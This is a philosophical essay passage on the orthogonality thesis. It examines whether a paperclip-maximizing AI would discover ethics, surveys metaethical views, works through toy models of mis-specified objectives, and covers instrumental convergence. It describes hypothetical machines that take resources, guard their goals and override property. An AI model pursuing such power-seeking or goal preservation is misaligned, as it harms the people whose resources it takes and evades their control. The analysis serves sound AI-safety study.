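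Other critics think that intelligence can't develop without values. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be so, but an organism's needs aren't the same as morality. A machine could learn whatever helps it make paperclips, much as a wasp learns what helps it survive. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, hypothesizes more specifically that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If he is right, removing a system's ability to learn about moral considerations might also damage its ability to learn from evidence. This would count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, but the weak form could still be true.

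### Petersen on goals that the machine must work out

It is hard to say exactly what counts as a paperclip. A definition would have to settle whether to include staples, clips only 20 nanometres long, and clips so flimsy that they snap at the first touch. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that no builder could settle every such question beforehand, so the machine would have to learn what its own final goal is. But learning requires a standard of success, and that standard then looks like the machine's real final goal. Petersen proposes that the machine aim at coherence, which can guide its reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. If its instructions both demand and forbid clips under 20 nanometres, for example, it has to find some way to reconcile them.

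Petersen doesn't think coherence is enough for ethics. As the philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out, a perfectly coherent Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible seems conceivable. The rest of Petersen's argument relies on software's ability to copy and alter itself. A machine with a coherent plan needs its future selves to carry the plan out, but this ability leaves no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so the machine will see anything that carries its goal forward as a successor. It will also see that it is the successor of the people who designed it, so its goal depends partly on their aims, which included having clips that hold paper. Their aims are mixed up with those of other people, again without sharp boundaries, so the machine ends up looking for the most coherent way to fit everybody's goals together. Petersen thinks that this is plausibly just what ethical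 reasoning is.

The backward step is the doubtful one. A machine protects its goal in the future because doing so leads to more paperclips, but it has no similar reason to take on goals from the past. It could learn exactly why people wanted paperclips and treat this only as a historical fact. Petersen can reply that a machine that doesn't yet know its goal has no settled basis for dismissing its designers' aims. This is a good reply if the builder left the goal vague, but the builder might specify the alloy, the shape and the range of sizes, each to a fixed tolerance. Petersen concedes that if a goal as simple as that is enough for genuine superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

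### Moral truths that the machine might discover

Moral realists have a more direct reason to expect the machine's goals to change. A machine able to take over the world would have to discover many truths, including abstract ones such as those of mathematics, so it would be odd if it missed only the moral ones. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that if moral truths are real in the sense that mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about moral values. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer also hope that the capacity for instrumental reason might lead to moral insight.

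Parfit describes a man with a preference that seems irrational in itself. The man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. If this preference is irrational, perhaps preferring paperclips to people is irrational too, and a very intelligent machine would notice that. Bostrom answers that the man may be irrational without being unintelligent, because he could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

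Petersen doubts even that, and borrows a character from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Her planning does look defective, but that is because what she cares about changes twice a week, whereas a paperclip maximizer has the same goal every day.

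A machine that discovers that turning people into paperclips is wrong might still not care. Universalist moral internalism, if true, would rule this out, since it holds that any mind that understands what is right must be motivated by it. Häggström's "Moral Realism Tall Order" combines this kind of internalism with two other claims, that there are moral truths and that any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and it requires that knowing these truths compel the agent to act on them. In figures that Dung takes from a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured moral internalism, which links moral judgement to motivation, and about 45% favoured externalism, which denies the link. The first two figures can't simply be combined to estimate how many hold both views, since realists are probably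 more likely than others to be externalists. Many internalists also hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

Dung argues that even a strong internalism wouldn't protect anyone. A professor of ethics might give superb moral advice and never feel the slightest urge to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor's statements are genuine moral judgements. They would likewise say that a machine that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips doesn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong.

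A realist can answer that this turns internalism, a claim about minds, into a rule about words. On the realist's view, anyone who fully grasped what is bad about suffering would be moved by it, so the machine must be failing to understand something. Arbital replies that if the machine predicts everything people will say and think about morality, and has no other deficit, its lack of "true understanding" won't stop it from buying the wire. If the lack does make it a worse scientist or planner, the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is false, but someone would have to show why it does. Bostrom allows that an agent could reason perfectly about means and ends and still lack some further faculty it needs to fully comprehend the moral facts.

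A moral realist can accept the orthogonality thesis. They can believe that people matter and paperclips don't, and also that some very clever machines would never care. If a fully capable paperclip maximizer is possible, that rules out only universalist moral internalism.

### Christiano's doubt about near-certainty

In the comments on the Arbital article, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects to the 99% confidence that some readers, including Yudkowsky, had expressed in the thesis, though he does not expect machines to become kind by thinking hard. Yudkowsky took the thesis to be true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had read it more strictly, as requiring that the efficiency gap shrink to nothing as systems become more sophisticated. He thought 99% was much too high even for the claim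 that a paperclip maximizer could be half as efficient as its rivals, though he would at least call that version "very likely".

In his view, the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power could probably have any goal. That has no bearing on efficiency, which matters for real machines because their resources are limited. A powerful agent might contain many internal processes, some of which spread just because they are good at spreading, and it might take constant effort to keep them working towards paperclips. A rival that let its character drift would avoid that effort. It may also be impossible to build general-purpose competence first and aim it at a goal afterwards. If the goal has to shape the machine's behaviour at every level, complicated goals will require more resources than simple ones.

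How much would a small inefficiency matter? Christiano offers a toy model in which two projects race and the more productive one wins. Each project's productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two in either direction, and one project has a 5% handicap. If $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, its chance of winning is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right) \approx \Phi(-0.052) \approx 0.48$$

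The handicap lowers its chance from 50% to about 48%. Christiano calls such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. He worries more that people will estimate one approach to be 10% as effective as another when it is a tiny fraction of that.

Defenders can point to mathematical work on agents that modify themselves while keeping whatever goal they started with. According to Arbital, this work has given no hint that orthogonality is false. However, the most recent designs it describes, from early 2017, needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. Designs like these can't settle a dispute about efficiency, and Christiano's doubt about 99% seems justified.

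If the orthogonality thesis fails for some goals, that is no comfort to the builder's neighbours. Christiano thought that if it failed for some goal, that goal was much more likely to be "human values" than paperclips. A paperclip maximizer might then work well, while a machine that cared about people would be hard or impossible to make competitive.

### What this means for the builder

If the orthogonality thesis is true, (a) someone can design a paperclip maximizer without using moral concepts, and (b) the machine need not consider morality. The claim that no moral question arises would then be right on these two points.

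The thesis has no bearing on (c), whether building the machine is open to moral assessment, and the machine's indifference is not evidence that the builder's choice is merely a matter of taste. Suppose a paperclip maximizer repeatedly redesigns itself and still maximizes paperclips. As Arbital points out, people watching it would learn which programs lead to more paperclips. They could not learn from this whether paperclips are worth as much as people, since the machine never investigated that question.

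If the thesis is false, the effect on the claim depends on why. If it fails in one of the ways Christiano describes, some goals are harder to pursue than others, but the machine still needn't think about morality. If Petersen or the realists are right, or if Müller and Cannon are right about what any general intelligence would do, then moral reasoning is part of how a sufficiently capable machine thinks, and the claim is also wrong about (b). On Petersen's account even (a) is in some doubt, because working out what counts as a paperclip raises the question of what people want paperclips for.

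A builder might hope for this and switch the machine on, trusting it to discover ethics before it runs out of wire. Petersen himself estimates about a 30% chance that this hope is right. Häggström, who is sceptical of the Tall Order, argues that it deserves a probability above zero but below one, which still leaves a risk to humanity. We can sensibly ask whether anyone may take that risk with other people's lives, so (c) comes up again. If the hope came true, the machine would do what is right regardless of what its designers wanted, as *Against Coercion* emphasises, so the builder would not have made a paperclip maximizer.

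## Whether morality is itself a kind of wanting

A paperclip maximizer might learn everything people think about right and wrong and still keep buying wire. Someone who believes that no moral question arises may try to argue that people, too, only have wants. When the townspeople call it wrong to take all the wire, perhaps they are only expressing their want for a dry town, while the builder wants paperclips. If so, there is no higher standard for judging the builder's wants, and (c), whether building the machine is open to moral assessment, seems to disappear.

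This defence depends on what morality is, and philosophers disagree about that. It doesn't depend on what the machine is like or how engineers phrase their advice.

### Realists, anti-realists and relativists

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. On this view, if building the machine is wrong, it would still be wrong even if everyone wanted it built. The builder can then be mistaken about (c), just as a person can be mistaken about the height of a flood bank.

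The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides the opponents of realism into three groups. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements don't aim at truth. A. J. Ayer held that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think that moral judgements do aim at truth but are never true, because nothing in the world makes them so. They see morality roughly as an atheist sees religion, and PhilPapers adds that the illusion may be biologically useful. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think these depend on us, much as a diamond is worth $1,000 only because people value it, even though it is made of carbon whatever they believe.

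"Moral judgements are only wants" could mean that people use them to *report* wants or to *express* them. If the townsperson is reporting a want, "taking the wire is wrong" means "I disapprove of taking the wire". The builder can't sensibly deny that the townsperson disapproves, so the two aren't contradicting each other, though they seem to be. Finlay's account, on which every "ought" is relative to an end, has a similar difficulty. If the townsperson is expressing a want, as on Ayer's account, longer sentences are hard to explain. Someone who says "If taking the wire is wrong, so is paying a friend to take it" hasn't disapproved of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of sentence a major and perhaps insurmountable challenge for Ayer.

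Relativists hold that a moral claim is true only relative to some person or group. A relativist can still be a moral realist, though people often confuse relativism with anti-realism. For example, a relativist could believe it is a fact about the universe that different castes have different duties. A handout on the philosopher Gilbert Harman in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) separates two relativist claims. One is that people can be subject to different ultimate moral requirements, so the builder might be exempt from a duty that binds the neighbours. The other is that every moral judgement refers implicitly to somebody's standards, so taking the wire could be wrong by the town's standards and fine by the builder's.

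To find out whether students are relativists at heart, Harman asks them to imagine Martians who land on Earth, are invulnerable to human weapons, don't care about humans at all, and have no reason not to harm us. Some students say it wouldn't be wrong for the Martians to harm us. Harman's own view was that telling someone they ought not to do something implies that they have a reason not to do it. He thought we would rightly resist the Martians, but that it would be odd to say they were doing wrong.

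The Martians are much like a paperclip maximizer, so Harman's view supports a "no" to (b), whether the machine must consider morality. It gives much less support for a "no" about the builder. Neighbours can sue builders or stop speaking to them, and most builders have friends who live near the river, so they have plenty of reasons to leave the wire alone. A builder whom no one could punish and who cared only about paperclips would be an exception, but Harman would still let the town resist.

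### Pearce and Yudkowsky on understanding pain

In 2013, Yudkowsky argued online with David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to bring happiness to all forms of life. Pearce thought that any mind that truly understood suffering would have to care about it.

Pearce's argument begins with Jane, who wants a hamburger. She would enjoy it only slightly more than a veggie burger, but having its throat slit is terrible for the cow. Jane puts her own weak preference first because it is the one she can feel. Pearce argues that this is a limit on her knowledge, and that building it into a theory of rational choice makes no more sense than putting the Earth at the centre of physics. An ideally rational agent would understand both preferences equally well and act on the stronger one.

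Pearce then describes how to make a human fanatic to whom paperclips seem supremely precious, perhaps with electrodes in the brain's reward centres. But an intelligent fanatic would study neuroscience and learn that this feeling comes only from certain connections in the brain, and would end if those connections were cut. Pearce says agony is different because it is bad in itself for whoever feels it and doesn't need an object. He thinks a superintelligence that discovered agony and wasn't disturbed by it would not have understood it.

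Yudkowsky replied that the fanatic is nothing like a paperclip maximizer. Paperclips don't *feel* precious to the machine, since it has no pleasure or pain. It can predict how creatures in pain will behave without being able to feel pain. For Pearce to be right, a fact would at some stage have to start determining what a mind does, however that mind is built, and Pearce never explained how this would happen.

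Yudkowsky also argued that the pull happiness seems to have is really the brain's record of its own motivation. In his view, when people imagine another mind that understands happiness, they imagine the pull as well. He had once been a follower of Pearce and said that he definitely rejected the idea in 2003, when he worked this out.

Pearce answered that heroin reportedly gives people bliss without desire, and that drugs can separate the brain's systems for pleasure and for wanting. If so, the goodness of bliss can't just be how motivation feels from the inside. This objection is reasonable, but it also weakens Pearce's own position, because if a mind can feel bliss without wanting anything, perhaps another could know all about agony without wanting it to stop.

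Another participant asked whether complete knowledge of pain requires feeling it. If it does, a machine without feelings lacks a fact, and Pearce could be right that grasping this fact would change what the machine wants. But the machine could still buy wire without knowing the fact, just as it could without moral understanding.

The builder, unlike the machine, has certainly felt pain. If Pearce is right, a builder who fully understood what a flood does to people would want to leave the wire alone, whereas on Yudkowsky's view the builder could fully understand it and not care. Callous people already seem to be like this, and their actions are still open to criticism.

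### Why Yudkowsky still counts paperclips as worse

Yudkowsky thinks that happiness is better than paperclips, even if a paperclip maximizer isn't making a mistake in pursuing paperclips, and that the machine could know this without caring. The machine doesn't disagree with him about any fact, because "better" and "leads to more paperclips" are different measures.

He had set out the theory behind this five years earlier. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, imagines a programmer who builds an AI to "do what I want". The AI gives 20 points to a world where the programmer weakly wants X and has 20 of it, and 60 points to a world where the programmer strongly wants Y and has 30 of it. These numbers fit a simple rule. If $w$ is the strength of the want (1 for weak, 2 for strong) and $q$ is the quantity of the thing wanted, the score is

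$$U = w \times q$$

The AI can raise this score by getting the programmer more of what they want, or by changing what they want. Their current desire may be hard to satisfy, but iron atoms are plentiful and last a very long time, so the AI alters the programmer's brain to crave iron atoms and then supplies them in huge numbers.

The builder could settle the quarrel over the wire in the same way, by drugging the water so that everybody loves paperclips and stops minding floods. If "right" just meant "wanted", this would be a good solution. Almost nobody would accept it, because people judge the drugged town by what they care about now. Yudkowsky concludes that wanting something doesn't make it right.

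Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one works out what 2 + 3 is, and it can get the answer wrong. The other works out what it will itself display. Whatever it displays is correct, but it isn't doing arithmetic. Yudkowsky thinks that people are like the first calculator. When they ask what they should do, they are asking something like "What will save my people from getting hurt? How can we all have more fun?", along with a thousand other things that nobody can fully write down. Moral arguments can change a person's values, but they start from this question, not from "How can I do whatever I want?"

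In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord asked where each person's question comes from, and whether someone whose preferences change meant something different by "should" before the change or was wrong at one of those times. Ord and another commenter, Allan Crossman, thought the position was really a form of relativism or anti-realism. There may be a fact about whether an action answers a given person's question, but nothing makes one person's question more correct than another's, except by the standards of those questions themselves.

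They have a point about the label, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term "minimal moral realist" fits Yudkowsky fairly well. A minimal moral realist rejects noncognitivism and error theory but doesn't also claim that moral facts are objective. For (c), it matters more whether the builder and the town are asking the same question. If they are, as Yudkowsky seems to think humans generally are, the builder can be wrong by the builder's own standards. If the builder asks only about paperclips, "it is wrong to take the wire" is still true as the townspeople mean it, but they can't expect the builder to care.

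### Nostalgebraist's flag and Byrnes's reply

The blogger nostalgebraist finds this way of thinking about values repellent. He compares people who worry about AI in this way to a soldier who says he would be waving a different flag if he had been born in another country, but who still goes to war and kills for the flag he has. The soldier believes there is no argument in his favour, so he can't argue with the enemy and can only shoot. His values count as values only because they were instilled in him, and anything else could have been instilled instead.

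Byrnes (2024), in *Response to nostalgebraist*, calls this a description of moral anti-realism and accepts nearly all of it. He says that if he had been born a sadistic sociopath, he would value causing pain, but he wasn't, so he values the absence of pain and intends to fight for it. He finds the soldier's wish to be allowed to give up his jewel "wildly confused" and asks why anyone would wish to give up the things they care about most.

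Byrnes and nostalgebraist also use "good" differently. Byrnes reads nostalgebraist as using it to mean something like "motivating, on reflection, to all intelligent beings", and thinks nothing in the universe is good in that sense. Byrnes himself uses the word for a cluster of things that probably includes friendship, beauty, justice and the elimination of suffering. He admits he lists these things because he is a human talking to humans.

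Byrnes cites attempts to talk sociopaths into kindness as evidence that moral appeals don't move every mind. He recalls, probably from a popular book on psychopaths, that these attempts fail and even make the sociopaths better at manipulating people. If this is true, it shows that some intelligent people are unmoved by moral reasons, but as one commenter objected, a moral realist can accept this too.

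Another commenter argued that any theory of ethics has to be able to justify putting people in jail. If the residents of a town take back their wire by force, they would like to give the builder a better justification than "we are on the other side". Realists have an advantage here because they can at least hope that the residents are right whichever side one is on. Byrnes can offer the builder reasons only if the builder already cares about some of the same things.

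This is uncomfortable for Byrnes, but it doesn't help the builder. Byrnes thinks a future belonging to AIs with no compassion or friendship would be bad and that people should try to prevent it, though he grants that he can't prove this. A defender who wanted to conclude from his anti-realism that people should leave the builder alone would have to add that people may not impose values they can't prove, which is itself a moral principle that nobody can prove.

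### If morality is wanting, whose wants count?

The main views have quite different implications for the builder.

| View | What "it is wrong to build this machine" amounts to | What follows for (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | A claim that is true or false whatever anyone wants | There is an answer, and the builder can get it wrong |
| Yudkowsky's view | A claim that building it is a bad answer to a fixed question about people's lives | There is an answer, though the machine needn't care about it |
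| Byrnes's anti-realism | A judgement based on things the speaker cares about, such as an end to suffering | People can assess and oppose the builder, but can't prove their case to every mind |
| Ayer's noncognitivism | An expression of disapproval | People can take sides, but no fact settles who is right |
| Relativism | A claim that is true relative to some standards | The answer may be different for the town and the builder |
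| Error theory | A claim that aims at truth and is false | The machine isn't wrong to build, but the builder has no moral right to build it either |

No moral claim about the machine is true on either Ayer's view or error theory. But only error theory makes the town's judgement a mistake, since Ayer's view leaves the town free to disapprove. Error theorists think moral judgements are failed attempts to describe the world, so a defender who relies on error theory has to give up the idea that morality is a kind of wanting.

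A defender who holds that moral judgements are themselves wants faces what we can call the collapse argument. The original claim was that building a paperclip maximizer depends on what the builder wants *and not on morality*. If moral judgements are wants, that contrast collapses, and the townsperson's "that's wrong" is a want as real as the builder's. The defender started by saying that nothing ranks above the builder's want, but the same reasoning gives that want no priority over anyone else's.

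Calling morality a kind of wanting seems to bring everyone affected into the question, because it gives no reason to count only what the builder wants. Saying that the builder should decide because it's the builder's project is a moral claim about who has the right to decide, and saying "because the builder wants it that way" just repeats one of the wants in dispute. The builder's own position also becomes less simple, since most people who want paperclips also want their neighbours to live.

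The defender's best reply is to accept all this but deny that it leads to a verdict. There are many conflicting wants, and people will fight or make a deal. Suppose the wire is worth $3,000 to the builder, and losing it would cause the town $50,000 of flood damage. The town can pay the builder $10,000 for it, and both come out ahead. On the defender's view, there is no further question of whether this outcome is *right*.

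Bargaining can achieve a lot without kindness. Byrnes points out that companies cooperate all the time without caring about each other's profits, through contracts, escrow and audited accounts. A commenter on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that conflicts between values have no solution by default, but that people can construct ways to resolve them and are better off if they do. How they ought to do this is a further question that concerns who may choose the machine's objective.

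But deals protect only people who have something to offer or to threaten with. Babies can't bargain at all. If the only house in the water's path belongs to a family with $500, they can't match the builder's $3,000, even though they could lose everything. Most people who hear about this family will think something has gone wrong. If moral judgements are wants, that reaction is one more want, and the defender has no reason to leave it out.

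With this reply, the defender also gives up part of the original claim. If the outcome depends on conflict and bargaining, it doesn't depend only on what the builder wants. The defender can still hold that no verdict exists apart from everybody's wants, and Byrnes would agree. But as participants, the builder and the neighbours still have to decide whether to build the machine, allow it or stop it, and knowing that no such verdict exists doesn't help them choose.

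### Carlsmith on why anti-realists still have ethics to do

In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* (2023), Carlsmith takes seriously the person who answers a moral argument with "whatever" and thinks that, if there is no moral truth to discover, they may as well do what they feel like in each case. He guesses that ethics is a very general form of deciding what to do rather than a search for facts, and people have decisions to make even if there are no moral facts.

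Saying "whatever" doesn't free anyone from consistency. A person can't both buy a suit and not buy it, whether or not they care about logic. Similarly, a builder can't follow both "I will always give everyone in town equal consideration" and "I will put my machine before anyone else's safety". Someone who claims to follow both is mistaken about what they will do.

Carlsmith is less impressed by a popular argument that incoherent preferences cost money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can charge them a small fee for each swap until they are back where they started but poorer. Carlsmith used to like this argument, but he now thinks that such traps are rare in real life and that escaping them means giving up something the person cared about, because all three preferences were real. The argument also fails against a builder who wants only paperclips, because those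 preferences are coherent.

The positive case comes in a second essay, *Seeing more whole* (Carlsmith, 2023), which argues that ethics helps people understand what they are doing and choose what to be. A man who writes that all men are equal while owning slaves has a false picture of himself, and a simple argument can show him that. In another example, someone eating pork chops is horrified to hear about a dog that spends months in a cramped metal crate, and then remembers how farms keep pigs. They may discover that they care about the pig too. If they don't, they can look for the difference that explains their reaction, such as soft fur, and ask whether they want to be a person who acts on it.

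A builder could do this too. Most builders would be furious if someone flooded their workshop to make thumbtacks, and noticing this might change how they see the neighbour's house. They might instead find that they care only about their own property, and would then have to decide whether to go on living that way. None of this requires moral facts independent of what people want.

Carlsmith admits that anti-realists have a harder time explaining what it means to get ethics *right*. When he considers a concentration camp, talking about what one cares about on reflection doesn't seem to be enough, though he isn't sure that an extra realm of moral facts would be enough either. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* raises a related worry about moral theories that aim to be simple and deep as well as to fit people's intuitions. The natural reason for wanting such a theory is that it is more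 likely to be true, so if anti-realism is correct, there may be no justification for seeking one.

Zhao's doubt is serious for anti-realists who hope to develop a grand theory. It is less of a problem for the builder, who can think about the neighbours without such a theory. But a builder who understood exactly what the machine would do, and still wanted only paperclips, could consider all of Carlsmith's questions and want the same thing afterwards. The neighbours can ask themselves the same questions, and they may well conclude that they are willing to be people who stop the builder.

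## How a single objective treats everything it leaves out

The machine that rebuilt its old press for a better chance of 2,000 paperclips also filled the flat next door with fumes. Its score had no term for the neighbour's air. The builder may never have thought about the neighbour, but the machine makes exactly the choices it would have made if the builder had put clean air into the score and multiplied it by zero:

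$$U = \text{clips} = \text{clips} + 0 \times \text{clean air}$$

A paperclip maximizer gives clean air zero weight, so it pollutes only when that leads to more paperclips. If the weight were negative, it would pollute for the sake of polluting. But even with zero weight, it would accept any amount of pollution to make one extra paperclip.

### A small weight can do as little as none

A builder who notices the problem may add a term for people. Suppose a town has 100 units of electricity for the winter. Each unit can make 10 paperclips or supply one person, and the score is the number of paperclips plus $w$ points for each person supplied. If the machine uses $x$ units for paperclips, its score is

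$$U(x) = 10x + w(100 - x) = 100w + (10 - w)x$$

For any $w$ below 10, the score goes up with every unit that the machine moves to paperclips, so it moves all of them.

| Points per person ($w$) | Units used for paperclips | Paperclips | People supplied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | any number | up to 1,000 | up to 100 | 1,000 |
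| 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,100 |

A builder who sets $w$ at 9.9 could sincerely say that the machine gives supplying a person with electricity almost as much weight as making ten paperclips. But the town still gets no electricity, just as if the score had no term for people. If $w$ is 11, everyone gets electricity and the machine makes no paperclips.

This all-or-nothing result depends on the straight lines in the example. Suppose the score is instead the number of paperclips plus 100 times the square root of the number of people supplied. The first person adds 100 points, the 25th adds about 10.1 and the 26th about 9.9, so the machine supplies 25 people and makes 750 paperclips. That is better for the town, but 75 people go without because of the curve the builder chose.

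People can also get electricity by being useful to the machine. If giving a mechanic electricity keeps the presses running and leads to 15 more paperclips, the machine will do so even when $w$ is zero. It will stop once it finds a way to mend the presses that uses less electricity.

### Asking for only 200 paperclips

Another obvious remedy is to cap the score. Suppose it counts paperclips only up to 200 and has no term for people. The machine needs 20 units to make those paperclips and gets the same score whatever happens to the other 80, so it might leave them for the town or waste them. A cap does make small weights effective, though. If each person supplied adds even 0.01 points, the machine makes its 200 paperclips and supplies 80 people.

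Doubt about the count changes this. Suppose one unit in ten, at random, produces a batch too brittle to hold paper, and the machine can't tell which batches are good. With 20 units, its chance of having 200 good paperclips is only about 12%. With 22 units the chance is about 62%, with 25 it is 97%, and with 30 it is 99.99%. Every further unit raises the expected score by a tiny amount, so a machine whose objective leaves out people has no reason to stop and uses all 100. If each person supplied adds half a point, the machine uses 25 units and supplies 75 people, because the 25th unit adds about 0.77 points to the expected score from paperclips and the 26th adds only about 0.30.

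The machine might also spend electricity on checking or guarding its paperclips. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* describes a machine whose only goal is to keep one button pressed for as long as possible. It would build fortresses around the button and store energy for repairs. Even with only one button to protect, the machine could always make it safer.

The builder could tell the machine to stop once it is 95% sure of success. The economist Herbert Simon similarly suggested in 1956 that agents could "satisfice" by carrying out any plan that passes a set threshold. With that rule, the machine has no reason to go beyond 25 units. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that satisficing is clearly safe. One sure way to pass the threshold is to build a second, powerful machine that maximizes, and the rule doesn't exclude that plan.

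### The choices inside a specification

Somebody had to decide that 200 paperclips are enough, and that every person adds the same number of points. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue that optimization necessarily involves value judgements like these. They follow an optimization problem from the first model to its use, looking for points where someone has to choose.

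To write the objective, the builder has to decide what counts as a paperclip, which Petersen thought nobody could fully settle in advance, and over what period to count. Suppose that running the press at full speed takes 100 units, makes 1,000 paperclips this year and wrecks the press, while running it gently takes 40 units and makes 400 paperclips a year for five years. A machine that counts only this year's paperclips runs the press at full speed and leaves the town in the dark, but one that counts all five years' runs it gently, makes 2,000 and does not need the other 60 units each year.

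The builder also chooses how the machine treats risk. The machine rebuilt the old press because doing so would make more paperclips on average. If the builder had told it to maximize the number of paperclips it was guaranteed to make, it would have left the press alone, and the neighbour would have had clean air.

An optimization also needs decision variables, the things the decision-maker can change. Laufer and colleagues point out that a modeler can list them without asking who is in control or whether they ought to be. Someone who models a regulatory fine as a number of dollars, for example, leaves out the officials and the deliberation that produce real fines. In the electricity example, the machine can allocate all 100 units, though in a real town they would belong to someone.

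Constraints set limits on what the machine may do. If it must supply electricity to at least 50 people, it supplies exactly 50 and makes 500 paperclips. It won't supply a 51st person, but it also can't cut off any of those 50, however many more paperclips it could make. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, prefer limits of this kind to a single number that tries to capture everything. They think setting boundaries and reacting quickly to problems, as courts do, can be more robust when people disagree, cheat or don't know enough. They concede that one number may be enough for something simple, like a robot vacuum cleaner.

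Somebody then has to measure things, which usually means simplifying them. A planner may describe a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. A delivery company may assume that its trucks always travel the same distance on a gallon, although traffic lights and speed make a difference. "Ten paperclips per unit" is the same sort of simplification.

The method used to solve the problem also affects what happens to the things the objective leaves out. A relaxation replaces a hard problem with an easier one, often by allowing more options. If the builder drops the rule about 50 people because it makes the problem too slow to solve, the computer may return a plan that breaks the rule. With an approximation, the builder accepts an answer close enough to the best one. If 1,000 paperclips are possible and the builder accepts any plan within 10% of that, up to ten units may go to the town or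 to waste.

The builder can settle all this by consulting only the builder's own wants, which supports a "yes" to (a), whether someone can design the machine without moral concepts. But these choices can each change who has electricity, so other people have a reason to ask how the builder made them.

### Deciding how much error to accept

Every measurement has some error, and philosophers of science have argued that deciding how much of it to accept is a value judgement. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, scientists who accept one have to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles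 isn't defective. This is the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from evidence.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and thought that settling on a probability is itself accepting a hypothesis. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found similar decisions earlier in research. When scientists tested whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, someone had to classify slides of liver tissue, some of which were borderline. Counting the borderline cases as tumours risks needless regulation, while counting them as healthy risks leaving the public exposed to a carcinogen.

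Jeffrey's reply is less helpful to a builder than to a scientist, because the machine has to act. Suppose it must work out which units of electricity are spare. For each unit it estimates the probability $p$ that somebody depends on it. If the builder treats cutting a person off as a loss of $L$ paperclips, the machine should take the unit when

$$10 > pL, \qquad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{10}{L}$$

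A builder who tells the machine to take any unit with a probability below 5% has in effect set $L$ at 200 paperclips. A limit of 1% sets it at 1,000. If 80 units are just under whichever limit is used, the 5% rule will cut off about four people on average, and the 1% rule fewer than one. The builder may have picked 5% only because it is a common figure in statistics, without considering what value of $L$ it implies.

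When mistakes harm other people, a builder choosing between 5% and 1% is deciding how much loss to them a paperclip justifies. The choice might be a matter of prudence if only the builder's own house could lose power.

Adding up errors can hide who suffers from them. Kloumann and Tygert discuss a method for estimating three or more unrelated averages from noisy data, which the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. The method lets each estimate depend on the others, and it lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true averages are. But a machine that used it to estimate how much electricity three streets need could reduce its total error while making its estimate for one street worse.

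### Why machines with different goals might want the same things

In the examples so far, the machine has controlled the electricity from the start. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that many capable machines would try to *get* control of such resources. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources unless someone took care to prevent it. All computation and physical action needs space, time, matter and energy, so nearly any goal is easier to reach with more of them. Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's similar list have since become what *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) calls the "standard model". That paper treats such goals as features to manage rather than failures to eliminate.

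Arbital illustrates the idea with four machines that make paperclips, make diamonds, keep a button pressed, and build a civilisation full of happy beings. All four can use more matter and energy. None of them needs a special desire for resources, just as people on a plane bought tickets to go somewhere, not because they love buying tickets.

A paperclip maximizer chooses the strategy it expects to produce the most paperclips, so a strategy has to beat every alternative, not just doing nothing. Trading with people may produce more paperclips than sitting idle but fewer than taking what they have. Arbital supposes that an unopposed superintelligent maximizer could make $10^{55}$ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and using all the matter it can reach. To expect it to respect property, we would need some reason to think that doing so would produce even more.

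Parts of this have some mathematical support. In 1966, the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem showing that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses related results to argue that acquiring information is a convergent instrumental goal, and finds some support for the same claim about money, energy and computing power.

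### Two models of neglected things

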